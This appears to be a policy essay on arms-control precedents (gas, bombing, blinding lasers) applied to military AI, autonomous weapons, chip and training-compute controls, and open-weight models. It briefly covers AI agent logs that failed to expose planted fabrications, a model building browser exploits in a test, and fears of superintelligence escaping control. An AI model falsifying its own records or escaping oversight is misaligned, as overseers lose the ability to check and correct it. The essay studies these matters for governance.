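The bans on gas shells and balloons failed even though states adopted them early, and the most successful rule on gas came after armies had used it on an enormous scale. Acting early seems to help when a weapon turns out to be of little use, but not much when the weapon turns out to be valuable. More hopefully, an early rule may be useful even after it fails. The 1899 declaration on gas gave diplomats something to build on in 1925, and the failed rules on bombing contributed to the protections for civilians that states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Those protections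 came seventy years after the bombing rules, and bombing in the meantime killed hundreds of thousands of people.

### Complete bans and conditional rules

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a defined weapon have mostly lasted, citing those on exploding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They find that rules allowing a weapon to be used against some targets but not others have tended to fail, citing those on submarines and aerial bombing and the CCW's original rules on mines. The limits on incendiary weapons also belong in this second group, since Russia and Syria have both dropped them on populated areas of Syria.

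Their explanation draws on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies cooperate without trusting each other. Two sides at war can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess which limit the other will observe. They are most likely to settle on a limit that is simple and conspicuous. Schelling's example was "no gas", which was easier to settle on than "some gas" because it left no questions about how much, where and against whom.

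The Second World War gives a fairly direct comparison, because the same governments faced limits on bombing cities and on using gas at the same time. Britain and Germany each feared the bombing of their cities and at first tried to attack only military targets. Their bombers were so inaccurate that a raid on a factory could look like a raid on the town around it. On 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and the limit was gone. Even then, neither side used gas against the other. Commanders could keep gas locked in depots, and a lost crew could not use it by mistake, whereas the aircraft that might hit a city were flying every night.

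Another possible explanation for that contrast is that militaries valued gas less than bombing. British air force leaders believed that bombing would destroy German morale, and nobody expected as much from gas. Armies also tend to insist on exceptions for the weapons they value most, so a complete ban may be a sign that states did not much want the weapon. If so, the restraint would have lasted under a looser rule too.

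The landmine treaties provide a little evidence, because they apply both kinds of rule to one weapon. The complete ban did far better than the conditions of 1980, which suggests that the form of the rule matters. But the states that joined the ban were the ones most willing to give up mines, which may explain part of the difference. The withdrawals of 2025 also show that a complete ban can lose members when the weapon's value rises. Some complicated rules have worked. American and Soviet treaties set detailed limits on missiles and launchers, but they involved only two main parties and applied in peacetime, so nobody had to interpret them during combat.

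### A use ban that is also a complete ban

Protocol IV has the strengths of a complete ban because states defined the forbidden use as a separate weapon. The protocol lets armies keep lasers and forbids one way of using them, much as the failed rules on submarines let navies keep submarines but forbade them to sink certain ships without warning. But Article 1 bans every use of a laser designed to blind the naked eye, with no exception for soldiers in open country, attacks after a warning or retaliation.

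The limits on submarine warfare required a captain to decide whether a particular ship was entitled to a warning, often in danger and with poor information. Under Article 1 of the laser ban, officials and engineers make the main decision in peacetime, when they choose what a laser is for. If they never order a blinding weapon, no soldier will be tempted to use one.

The protocol also contains a conditional rule, the duty in Article 2 to take precautions with all lasers. The difference between the two articles matters for any ban on one use of a common technology, because such a ban can work like a complete ban only if the forbidden use needs its own equipment. Expanding bullets and gas shells were separate items that an army could decline to buy, but the same aircraft could bomb both cities and railway yards.

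### Why one success cannot settle the matter

Crootof merged the two 2015 lists into twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed, and argued that the laser ban worked because so many of them applied. Armies had not adopted the weapon, its effects were well understood, doctors could not repair the injury, the public was alarmed, states were committed and the ban was narrow. Based on the same list, Crootof is sceptical about banning autonomous weapons.

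A few things made the laser ban less likely to hold. Lasers are accurate, so nobody could condemn them as indiscriminate. No earlier treaty dealt with them, many countries could make them, and violations would be difficult to detect. The ban's survival suggests that none of these problems was enough to defeat it on its own. It does not show which of the favourable features were necessary, because nobody has seen what would have happened if one had been missing. Low military value might have been enough without a treaty, or a treaty might have held even if the weapon had been quite useful, as the rule on expanding bullets has.

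Across the weapons in the table, the availability of a substitute matches the outcome more closely than timing or clarity does, which supports Crootof's emphasis. But ten rules are too few to test a dozen features, and the features tend to occur together, because a weapon with a good substitute is less likely to become common and a ban on an uncommon weapon is easier to draft. Watts admits that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh anything about the weapon itself. Crootof allows that it is "not inaccurate" to see every successful ban as the product of its own circumstances.

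The most useful evidence would be a record of an army that asked for a blinding laser after 1995 and was refused because of the treaty. The nearest known case is the Pentagon's cancellation of the LCMS, but that came eight days before the Vienna conference adopted the protocol, so it is evidence about American policy more than about the treaty.

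## How can a ban on a use hold without inspections?

Nobody inspects armies for blinding lasers, and many arms control agreements also lack inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight of any kind, not even a duty to report or a procedure for raising concerns. They consider such agreements fragile. But Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, list the bans on expanding bullets, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers among the rules that states regularly respect without any compliance measures.

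Reciprocity can sometimes restrain the use of a weapon without inspections. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bayonet with a serrated edge for sawing wood, which some German soldiers carried in the First World War. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers they found with one. The threat did not depend on a treaty, and it was credible partly because a captured soldier could hardly hide his bayonet.

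Most breaches are harder to spot, and some weapons are much more tempting than a bayonet. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can be used to work out how much detection is needed to counter a given temptation.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two rival governments each decide every month whether to keep a ban. A government's payoff is a number for how well it thinks it is doing. Its payoff is R in a month when both comply, P when both use the weapon, and T when it cheats while the other complies. The ban is worth having only if R is greater than P, and it needs enforcing only if T is greater than R.

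The letter d stands for the weight a government puts on the next month compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a benefit next month counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now. A government that doubts it will survive the war has a lower d. The letter p is the chance that the other side detects cheating in the month it happens. In the simplest version of the game, once cheating is detected, both sides use the weapon from then on.

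A government that cheats once gains T − R immediately. If the other side finds out, the cheat receives P instead of R in every later month. The loss next month counts for d × (R − P), the loss in the month after for d × d × (R − P), and so on. The whole series adds up to (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Since detection happens only with probability p, restraint pays if

p × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

which is the same as

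p ≥ ((1 − d)/d) × (T − R)/(R − P).

The condition also rules out repeated cheating, because a government that gets away with it once faces the same choice again the next month.

The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the temptation, T − R. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.9 and R − P is 2, so that a government caught cheating loses 18 in today's terms. If the temptation is 1, a detection rate of about 6 per cent is enough. If it is 10, the rate must be about 56 per cent. Above 18, no detection rate is enough, because a government would gain by cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

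The weight on the future matters just as much. With d at 0.5, getting caught lowers a state's payoff by only 2. Deterring the small temptation then takes a detection rate of 50 per cent, and no detection rate can deter the large one. A government close to defeat may give the future this little weight.

The laser ban is probably at the easy end of this range. American commanders saw so little use for blinding lasers that T may have been no higher than R, in which case the ban needed no detection to hold. A ban on a weapon that commanders badly wanted could fail without inspectors.

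### What the model leaves out

False alarms are the most serious omission. If there were a 5 per cent chance each month that one side wrongly concluded the other had cheated, two honest governments would keep the ban for only twenty months on average. Honesty would also be worth less, since the ban might collapse anyway. With the other numbers unchanged, the required detection rate would rise from 6 to 13 per cent for the small temptation and from 56 to 86 per cent for the large one.

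Real governments can respond less drastically, by protesting or by retaliating once and then stopping. A milder response does less damage if the alarm is false, but it also deters cheating less. An arms control analysis in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

The model has only two players, but Protocol IV has 111 parties. One breach would not end restraint among all of them, and each government might prefer to leave the punishment to others. The model fits armed groups even less well, because they cannot join the treaty and a group that expects to be destroyed within months cares little about the future. Reciprocity also does not protect people who cannot retaliate in kind, such as the victims of poison gas in China and Syria.

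The condition also leaves out how badly a government suffers if it complies while its rival cheats. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak monitoring gives governments a reason to cheat first, because each expects the others to cheat.

Stigma and domestic law work in the other direction, by reducing the temptation to break a ban. An officer may refuse to use a weapon, as Zinni did with the dazzlers in Somalia, a military lawyer may object, or a prosecutor may bring charges. A government can face some of these consequences even if the enemy never learns of the breach. If they reduced the temptation from 10 to 2, the required detection rate would fall from 56 to 11 per cent. Nobody can measure disgust or legal risk in these units, but the calculation suggests that training manuals and criminal codes could do as much as inspectors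 for some bans. They will do less in a country whose officers and courts cannot refuse the government.

### When inspection reveals too much

When cheating is too unlikely to be detected, inspections could help, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. If the first state allows monitoring, cheating becomes easier to detect, but its rival may also learn where to attack.

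A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little that the watching state gains no more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal, which is the security requirement. No deal is possible when deterring cheating would take more openness than the watched state can safely allow.

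Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

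Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring carried no security risk, states could always make a deal, however great the temptation. Their result differs from the limit of 18 in the simpler game because they model building weapons, which takes time. A state that detects cheating at once can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so the cheat gains nothing. Under a ban on use, the cheat has usually gained its advantage by the time anyone can detect the breach. Perfect detection may therefore be enough for a ban on building a weapon but not for a ban on using one.

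### Telling one use from another

How much monitoring a rule needs depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and industry used each one. When the uses are hard to tell apart, closer inspection is needed. If the technology is also in use everywhere, inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the rule. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where states almost never reach agreements.

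Two uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart as it develops. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

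Vaynman and Volpe rate military drones as easy to tell apart from civilian ones until 2006 and hard to tell apart since then. They expect military AI to fall into the "dead zone" for arms control too, because it will differ from civilian AI in source code that governments will not want to share. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, which amounts to a use ban. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

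Military lasers are rated as easy to tell apart from civilian ones, but Protocol IV has to separate one military laser from another. Injuries can provide evidence, because victims usually survive and a doctor can examine their eyes months later. Retinal burns could not show whether the laser was designed to blind, but a cluster of them would give investigators a reason to ask.

A drone strike leaves no such clue. If a small drone drops a grenade on a soldier, the wound is the same whether a pilot or software chose him. The wreckage may also be the same, since a remotely controlled drone can carry the camera and computer it needs to attack by itself. Gubrud and Altmann warn that making such a drone autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. An investigator who recovered an intact drone might find an autonomous mode in its memory, but would still have to show that it was on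 during the strike.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors identified it by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Scharre and Lamberth note that even if a government let inspectors read a drone's software, it could install a different version as soon as they left.

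A treaty could avoid the problem by banning something visible, such as all small armed drones, however they choose their targets. Some Cold War treaties did this by limiting whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but thinks it is too late because about 40 countries already have armed drones.

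Altmann suggests looking for suspicious behaviour instead, such as a weapon reacting faster than any operator could, or a swarm splitting into more groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. These signs would help detect large or very fast attacks, but not a single drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target in the last few seconds.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had been in control. The army operating the drone would record each attack at the operator's console and keep the recording itself. The recording would include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.

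A small device at the console, called a glass box because anyone may examine its design, would store the time of the attack and a hash of the recording. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The console would send the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which would also record when the weapon fired. If the command came before the shot and the drone holds the console's hash, investigators can conclude that the console and the drone were in contact at the time.

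An international body would collect the hashes on regular visits or over a secure connection. Months later it could ask for the recording of a particular strike, chosen at random or because of suspicion, and check it against the hash. The scheme still requires inspections, but only of a few simple devices. Foreign officials would never see the weapon's software, and would see the recording only when it no longer had military value. Altmann adds that armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small.

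The main weakness of a sealed record is that it shows only that nobody has altered it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, not weapons, reports a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in such records. A log kept outside the software running the agent exposed all 28, while a log that the software kept about itself exposed none. By the standard in *Hearsay* (2026), a log signed only by the system that recorded it does not count as independently checkable.

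The glass box on the drone is a partial answer, because it could detect a missile launch without relying on the console. But the army that owns the drone would also hold the box between visits, and it could send out an unregistered drone with no box.

The video has similar limits. Convincing fake video has become much easier to make since 2013. The hash helps because the army would have to prepare a forgery by the time of the attack, rather than when questions arose. But it would not help if the army told an operator to press a button whenever the software suggested a target, because the recording would be genuine.

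Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and operators to confirm an attack with an unmistakable action. A recording can show that action more easily than the judgement behind it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can be provably unaltered and still fail to establish the fact on which a legal decision depends.

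On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was outdated data in the Pentagon's AI-based Maven Smart System, which still listed the site as a military compound. If that account is right, a sealed record might show that a named officer approved the target, but investigators would still have to find out what the officer knew, how long the decision took and whether anyone had checked the data.

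Others have proposed building the rule into the weapon's hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might use such hardware to prove to one another that their drones require a person's approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes logs that stay with their owner until an incident, like an aircraft's black box. Similar devices might help to verify limits on training large AI models, but a data centre is much easier to find than a drone made from commercial parts, and a government that wanted to cheat would buy chips without the rule built in.

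### Inquiry after a strike

Records of strikes are most useful when investigators can compare them with a separate list of attacks, which the side under attack can compile from its casualties, wreckage and video. If a treaty required a sealed recording of every strike, an army that could not produce the recording for a listed attack would have to explain why. Investigators could then treat the missing recording as evidence, which would partly solve the problem of unlogged attacks.

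This would also produce false alarms. A console might be destroyed before anyone collected its hashes. The attacked side might invent a strike, or it might blame the wrong army, especially if both armies used the same commercial drones. The treaty would need some allowance for lost records, and an army could hide a few illegal attacks within that allowance.

Delay is another difficulty. Altmann expects the treaty body to wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before asking for a recording. In the repeated game, a delay of twelve months with d at 0.9 reduces the loss from getting caught from 18 to about 5. A temptation of 10 would then outweigh that loss even if the inquiry were certain to succeed. With d at 0.99, the delay would make little difference, because a government that confident of its future would still care about a punishment a year away.

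## Could states control AI development instead?

A government that breaks a use ban has often gained its advantage before anyone can prove the breach. Other governments might therefore prefer to stop a dangerous technology while someone is still building it. Many AI models have already spread too far for that, but the most capable ones still depend on equipment that only a few companies can make.

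An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run the model on a vast set of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the results. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ (three trillion trillion) FLOP.

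After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their strongest models. It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the open-weight model.

### Chips

Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has used this concentration to restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries.

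Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Export controls probably explain only part of that gap, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. Chinese companies may also be getting around the controls. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips.

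Chip controls limit how much AI a country can train and run for any purpose, so they affect hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. They also do not restrain the governments that impose them. Countries that cannot buy advanced chips can raise the objection that defeated the American plan to ban poison gas exports in 1925, that the producing countries would keep the technology while denying it to others.

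### Large training runs

A government can also regulate the training run itself, by requiring developers to report large runs or by capping their size. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials can learn from these reports who is building the largest models, but the reporting requirement doesn't prevent anyone from building them.

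Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose caps on training compute in a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

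To prevent secret runs, the parties would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so a developer with a cluster just under the limit could not train a large model in any useful time.

This would be easier to enforce for large clusters than for small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 such chips, from their buildings and power use, and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

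Baker concluded that rules on chip-intensive AI training could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear arms control agreements. Governments would first have to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing their owners' data, and set up a limited inspection system that they could extend later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure, but weaker ones before them missed secret facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

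Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI is digital, private companies lead its development, and advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. Their view conflicts less with Baker's than it seems to, because Baker considers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips.

A rule on large training runs is also easier to enforce than a rule on how drones choose targets, because a drone can choose its target in seconds. A training run occupies a data centre for weeks or months, which gives other governments time to respond before it finishes.

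The main threat to a cap on training compute is better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would, a little over four years later, take 10²² FLOP, an amount 16 chips can perform in a week. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it reached ordinary computers, or stop the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict the research, although they accept that this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make the restriction easier to police.

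### Withholding the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can refuse customers, watch for misuse and update its safeguards. It loses most of that control when it publishes the weights. A government could forbid publication, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The value of withholding weights depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay in days, using the date when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a common index. Several major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached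 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat different figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures exclude models that companies have not released, so the full gap is probably wider.

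Withholding weights therefore seems to delay general access by three to ten months. That can be long enough to fix software that a new model could attack, if people install the fixes. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

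### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that wants to publish its weights can instead try to keep its model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and the trial-and-error practice tasks, but kept general coding. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

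Moonshot then tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the predecessor, Kimi K3. The filter thus cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The filter therefore lowered Kimi's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, so by this measure Moonshot achieved its stated aim.

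The filtered model was not harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that in December the filtered model performed about as well on three of these networks as a model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

A likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had greatly improved. Moonshot may also have applied the filter late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the underlying model had probably already learned from hacking material. Filtering from the start might remove more of the skill. But anyone with enough chips and data could try to train it back in, and a filter at one company doesn't affect the models its rivals publish.

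China may turn this kind of restraint into law. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The effect will depend largely on whether the final rules cover general-purpose models such as K3.1 Pro, which is good at hacking but isn't a dedicated hacking tool.

### Models too small to control

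The controls on chips and training runs barely affect the AI that recognises faces or finds targets. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015 on which many later systems build, performs about 8 billion operations to process one picture. Training takes about three times as many per picture, and the standard recipe goes through 1.28 million pictures 90 times, for a total of roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than 1/3,000 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. One H100 could in principle finish this training in under an hour. A network three times as demanding, trained on ten times as many pictures, would still need only about a hundredth of the threshold.

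Most users do not need to train a model from scratch, because they can download a trained one and adapt it. The adapted model can run on cheap equipment. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is stored on the phone. Military versions also exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, a small quadcopter, among the AI-enabled weapons that armies have already fielded.

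Scher and colleagues do not try to control such systems. They suggest narrowing their treaty's definition of AI to clearly exclude image recognition, which they call obviously safe, and would allow exemptions for self-driving cars. This makes sense for a treaty about superintelligence, but software that detects pedestrians so a car can avoid them does much of what a drone needs to find people to attack.

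Language models that could sort a population's messages are a mixed case. Training a new frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but governments can already download capable models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their proposed treaty would only cap further training of those models at 10²³ FLOP.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

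In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell describe a "misuse-use tradeoff", in which restricting what AI can do, or who can have it, may prevent more good uses than bad ones. They also trace the steps from a person's intention to misuse AI to the eventual harm, because society can intervene at later steps too, for example by protecting victims or punishing offenders. They argue that restricting a capability is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. They apply this reasoning to AI that predicts new toxins, makes harmful images or automates deceptive emails.

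Hacking skill meets these conditions fairly well. The possible damage is large, and police often cannot reach attackers in other countries. Moonshot's filter also seems to have been reasonably well targeted, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. But the filter also hindered some good uses, because a company checking its own software needs a model that can find flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations secure old systems that receive little attention.

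Face recognition and target detection fail the targeting condition. A developer cannot remove a network's ability to recognise a protester without also removing its ability to recognise a phone's owner. The potential harm may be great enough to justify some restriction, but restricting the capability would affect nearly every legitimate user, while a determined government could train its own network.

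Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that controls on AI development would harm science. Because the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, they expect that governments unsure of the danger will over-regulate, for instance by blocking publications or restricting researchers' travel. They would apply stricter oversight only to military systems in which AI contributes to decisions about lethal force. This proposal is closer to a rule on use than to a control on research.

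### Does the laser ban support a ban on development?

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty whose parties would promise, in its first article, not to develop or deploy superintelligence. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits a threat that already exists, so they quote Article 1 of Protocol IV as a precedent for "preventing the development of dangerous new technology".

This misstates the law, since the protocol bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers. Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, noting that the protocol does not try to keep anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. They say their own treaty must be stronger. But the protocol does not ban deliberate production either.

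The claim is easier to defend as history. A ban on use can discourage development when the weapon has no purpose beyond the banned use. Perry's assurance to Congress in 1996 suggests that the blinding laser ban did so, although the Pentagon had cancelled the LCMS before states adopted the protocol.

A more basic difference is how the harm happens. A blinding laser in a warehouse injures nobody, so a ban on firing it addresses the danger. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence could escape its makers' control and kill everyone, whatever its intended use. If they are right, a ban on use would come too late, and Protocol IV is a poor model for their proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development, is a closer legal match. For inspections, the draft relies on nuclear and chemical treaties, which suit that purpose much better.

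Protocol IV shows that states can agree on a rule early, but real devices, the ZM-87 and the LCMS, did much to end their indifference. A working superintelligence could not spur states to agree in time, because by the draft's reasoning the treaty would have failed by the time one existed.

### Combining the two kinds of rule

States have to ban uses of face recognition and target detection rather than control their development, because no practical limit on chips or training would restrict these technologies. Such a ban has to rely on clear rules, the threat of retaliation, and investigation after a breach.

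For the largest models, bans on use and controls on development can complement each other because they restrain different groups. A criminal gang will ignore a promise between governments, but it cannot train a frontier model, and withholding weights can keep it from getting the newest models for some months. Development controls do much less to restrain the governments that run them. The United States could deny advanced chips to every rival and still connect its own models to its nuclear command system. Even if a treaty capped training for everyone, the United States could still connect the models it already had.

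Development controls can also give states time to negotiate a use ban, though at present they give very little. Closed AI models are only months ahead of open ones, whereas the ICRC's experts had allowed 20 or 30 years for blinding lasers. States adopted the laser protocol fourteen months after the experts preparing the review conference first took it up, which was quick for a treaty. Governments that waited for a dangerous new AI capability to appear and then negotiated at the same speed would probably finish after anyone could download it. They would have to start earlier, with a rule that bans a specific purpose, whichever model is used.

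## Could a use ban work for autonomous weapons that attack people?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2013. In November 2015 Human Rights Watch sent the convention's delegates a memorandum that offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model. Human Rights Watch urged them to agree in 2016 to negotiate a protocol against "fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to finish within one or two years. Later that month Crootof argued in reply that the laser ban was a poor precedent. The delegates did not start negotiating in 2016, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to do so.

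### The case for the laser ban as a model

Human Rights Watch argues that five worries led states to ban blinding lasers and that all five apply to autonomous weapons. One is public revulsion. In 1995 the European Parliament, using the language of the Martens Clause, condemned deliberate blinding as contrary to humanity and the public conscience. Human Rights Watch thinks leaving a machine to decide whom to kill offends the same principles. But people objected to the wound that blinding lasers cause, whereas autonomous weapons kill with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons. The public does seem uneasy about autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, though such a treaty could be much milder than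 a ban.

Critics also worry about harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to have trouble telling fighters from civilians, and judging whether the military gain from an attack justifies the likely civilian deaths. It adds that the weapons have no compassion to restrain them. The argument about civilians is stronger here than it was for blinding lasers, which were accurate and whose critics talked mostly about injured soldiers. The laser ban therefore gives this argument little support.

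The memorandum also warns that the weapons will spread. In an open letter of July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare materials. Human Rights Watch fears that rulers would use them against their own people, since a machine cannot refuse an order to commit a war crime. A similar fear helped change American policy on blinding lasers in 1995, but commanders then also thought they could do without the weapon.

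The closest parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is the disagreement over existing law. Sweden believed that blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, but argued in a 1994 working paper that a general principle is not enough when governments need a definite answer about a new weapon. Governments that disagreed about existing law could therefore support the same protocol. Governments now disagree similarly about autonomous weapons, and a specific rule could settle the question without any of them having to admit they were wrong about the law.

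The last parallel is the protection of legitimate technology. Several delegations in Vienna insisted that a protocol must not hamper ordinary lasers, and Protocol IV did not hamper them. Human Rights Watch likewise promises that its proposal would not hamper self-driving cars or remotely controlled drones. However, the proposal goes further than Protocol IV because it would combine a ban on use with a ban on research and development aimed solely at fully autonomous weapons.

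Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers were one type of device and would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It concludes that this makes a ban even more urgent. That may be right, but armies will also be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform war.

### Why Crootof rejects the comparison

Crootof makes this objection in detail. Crootof considers twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed and finds that only one, the engagement of campaigners and the public, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The others are irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggest that states will resist.

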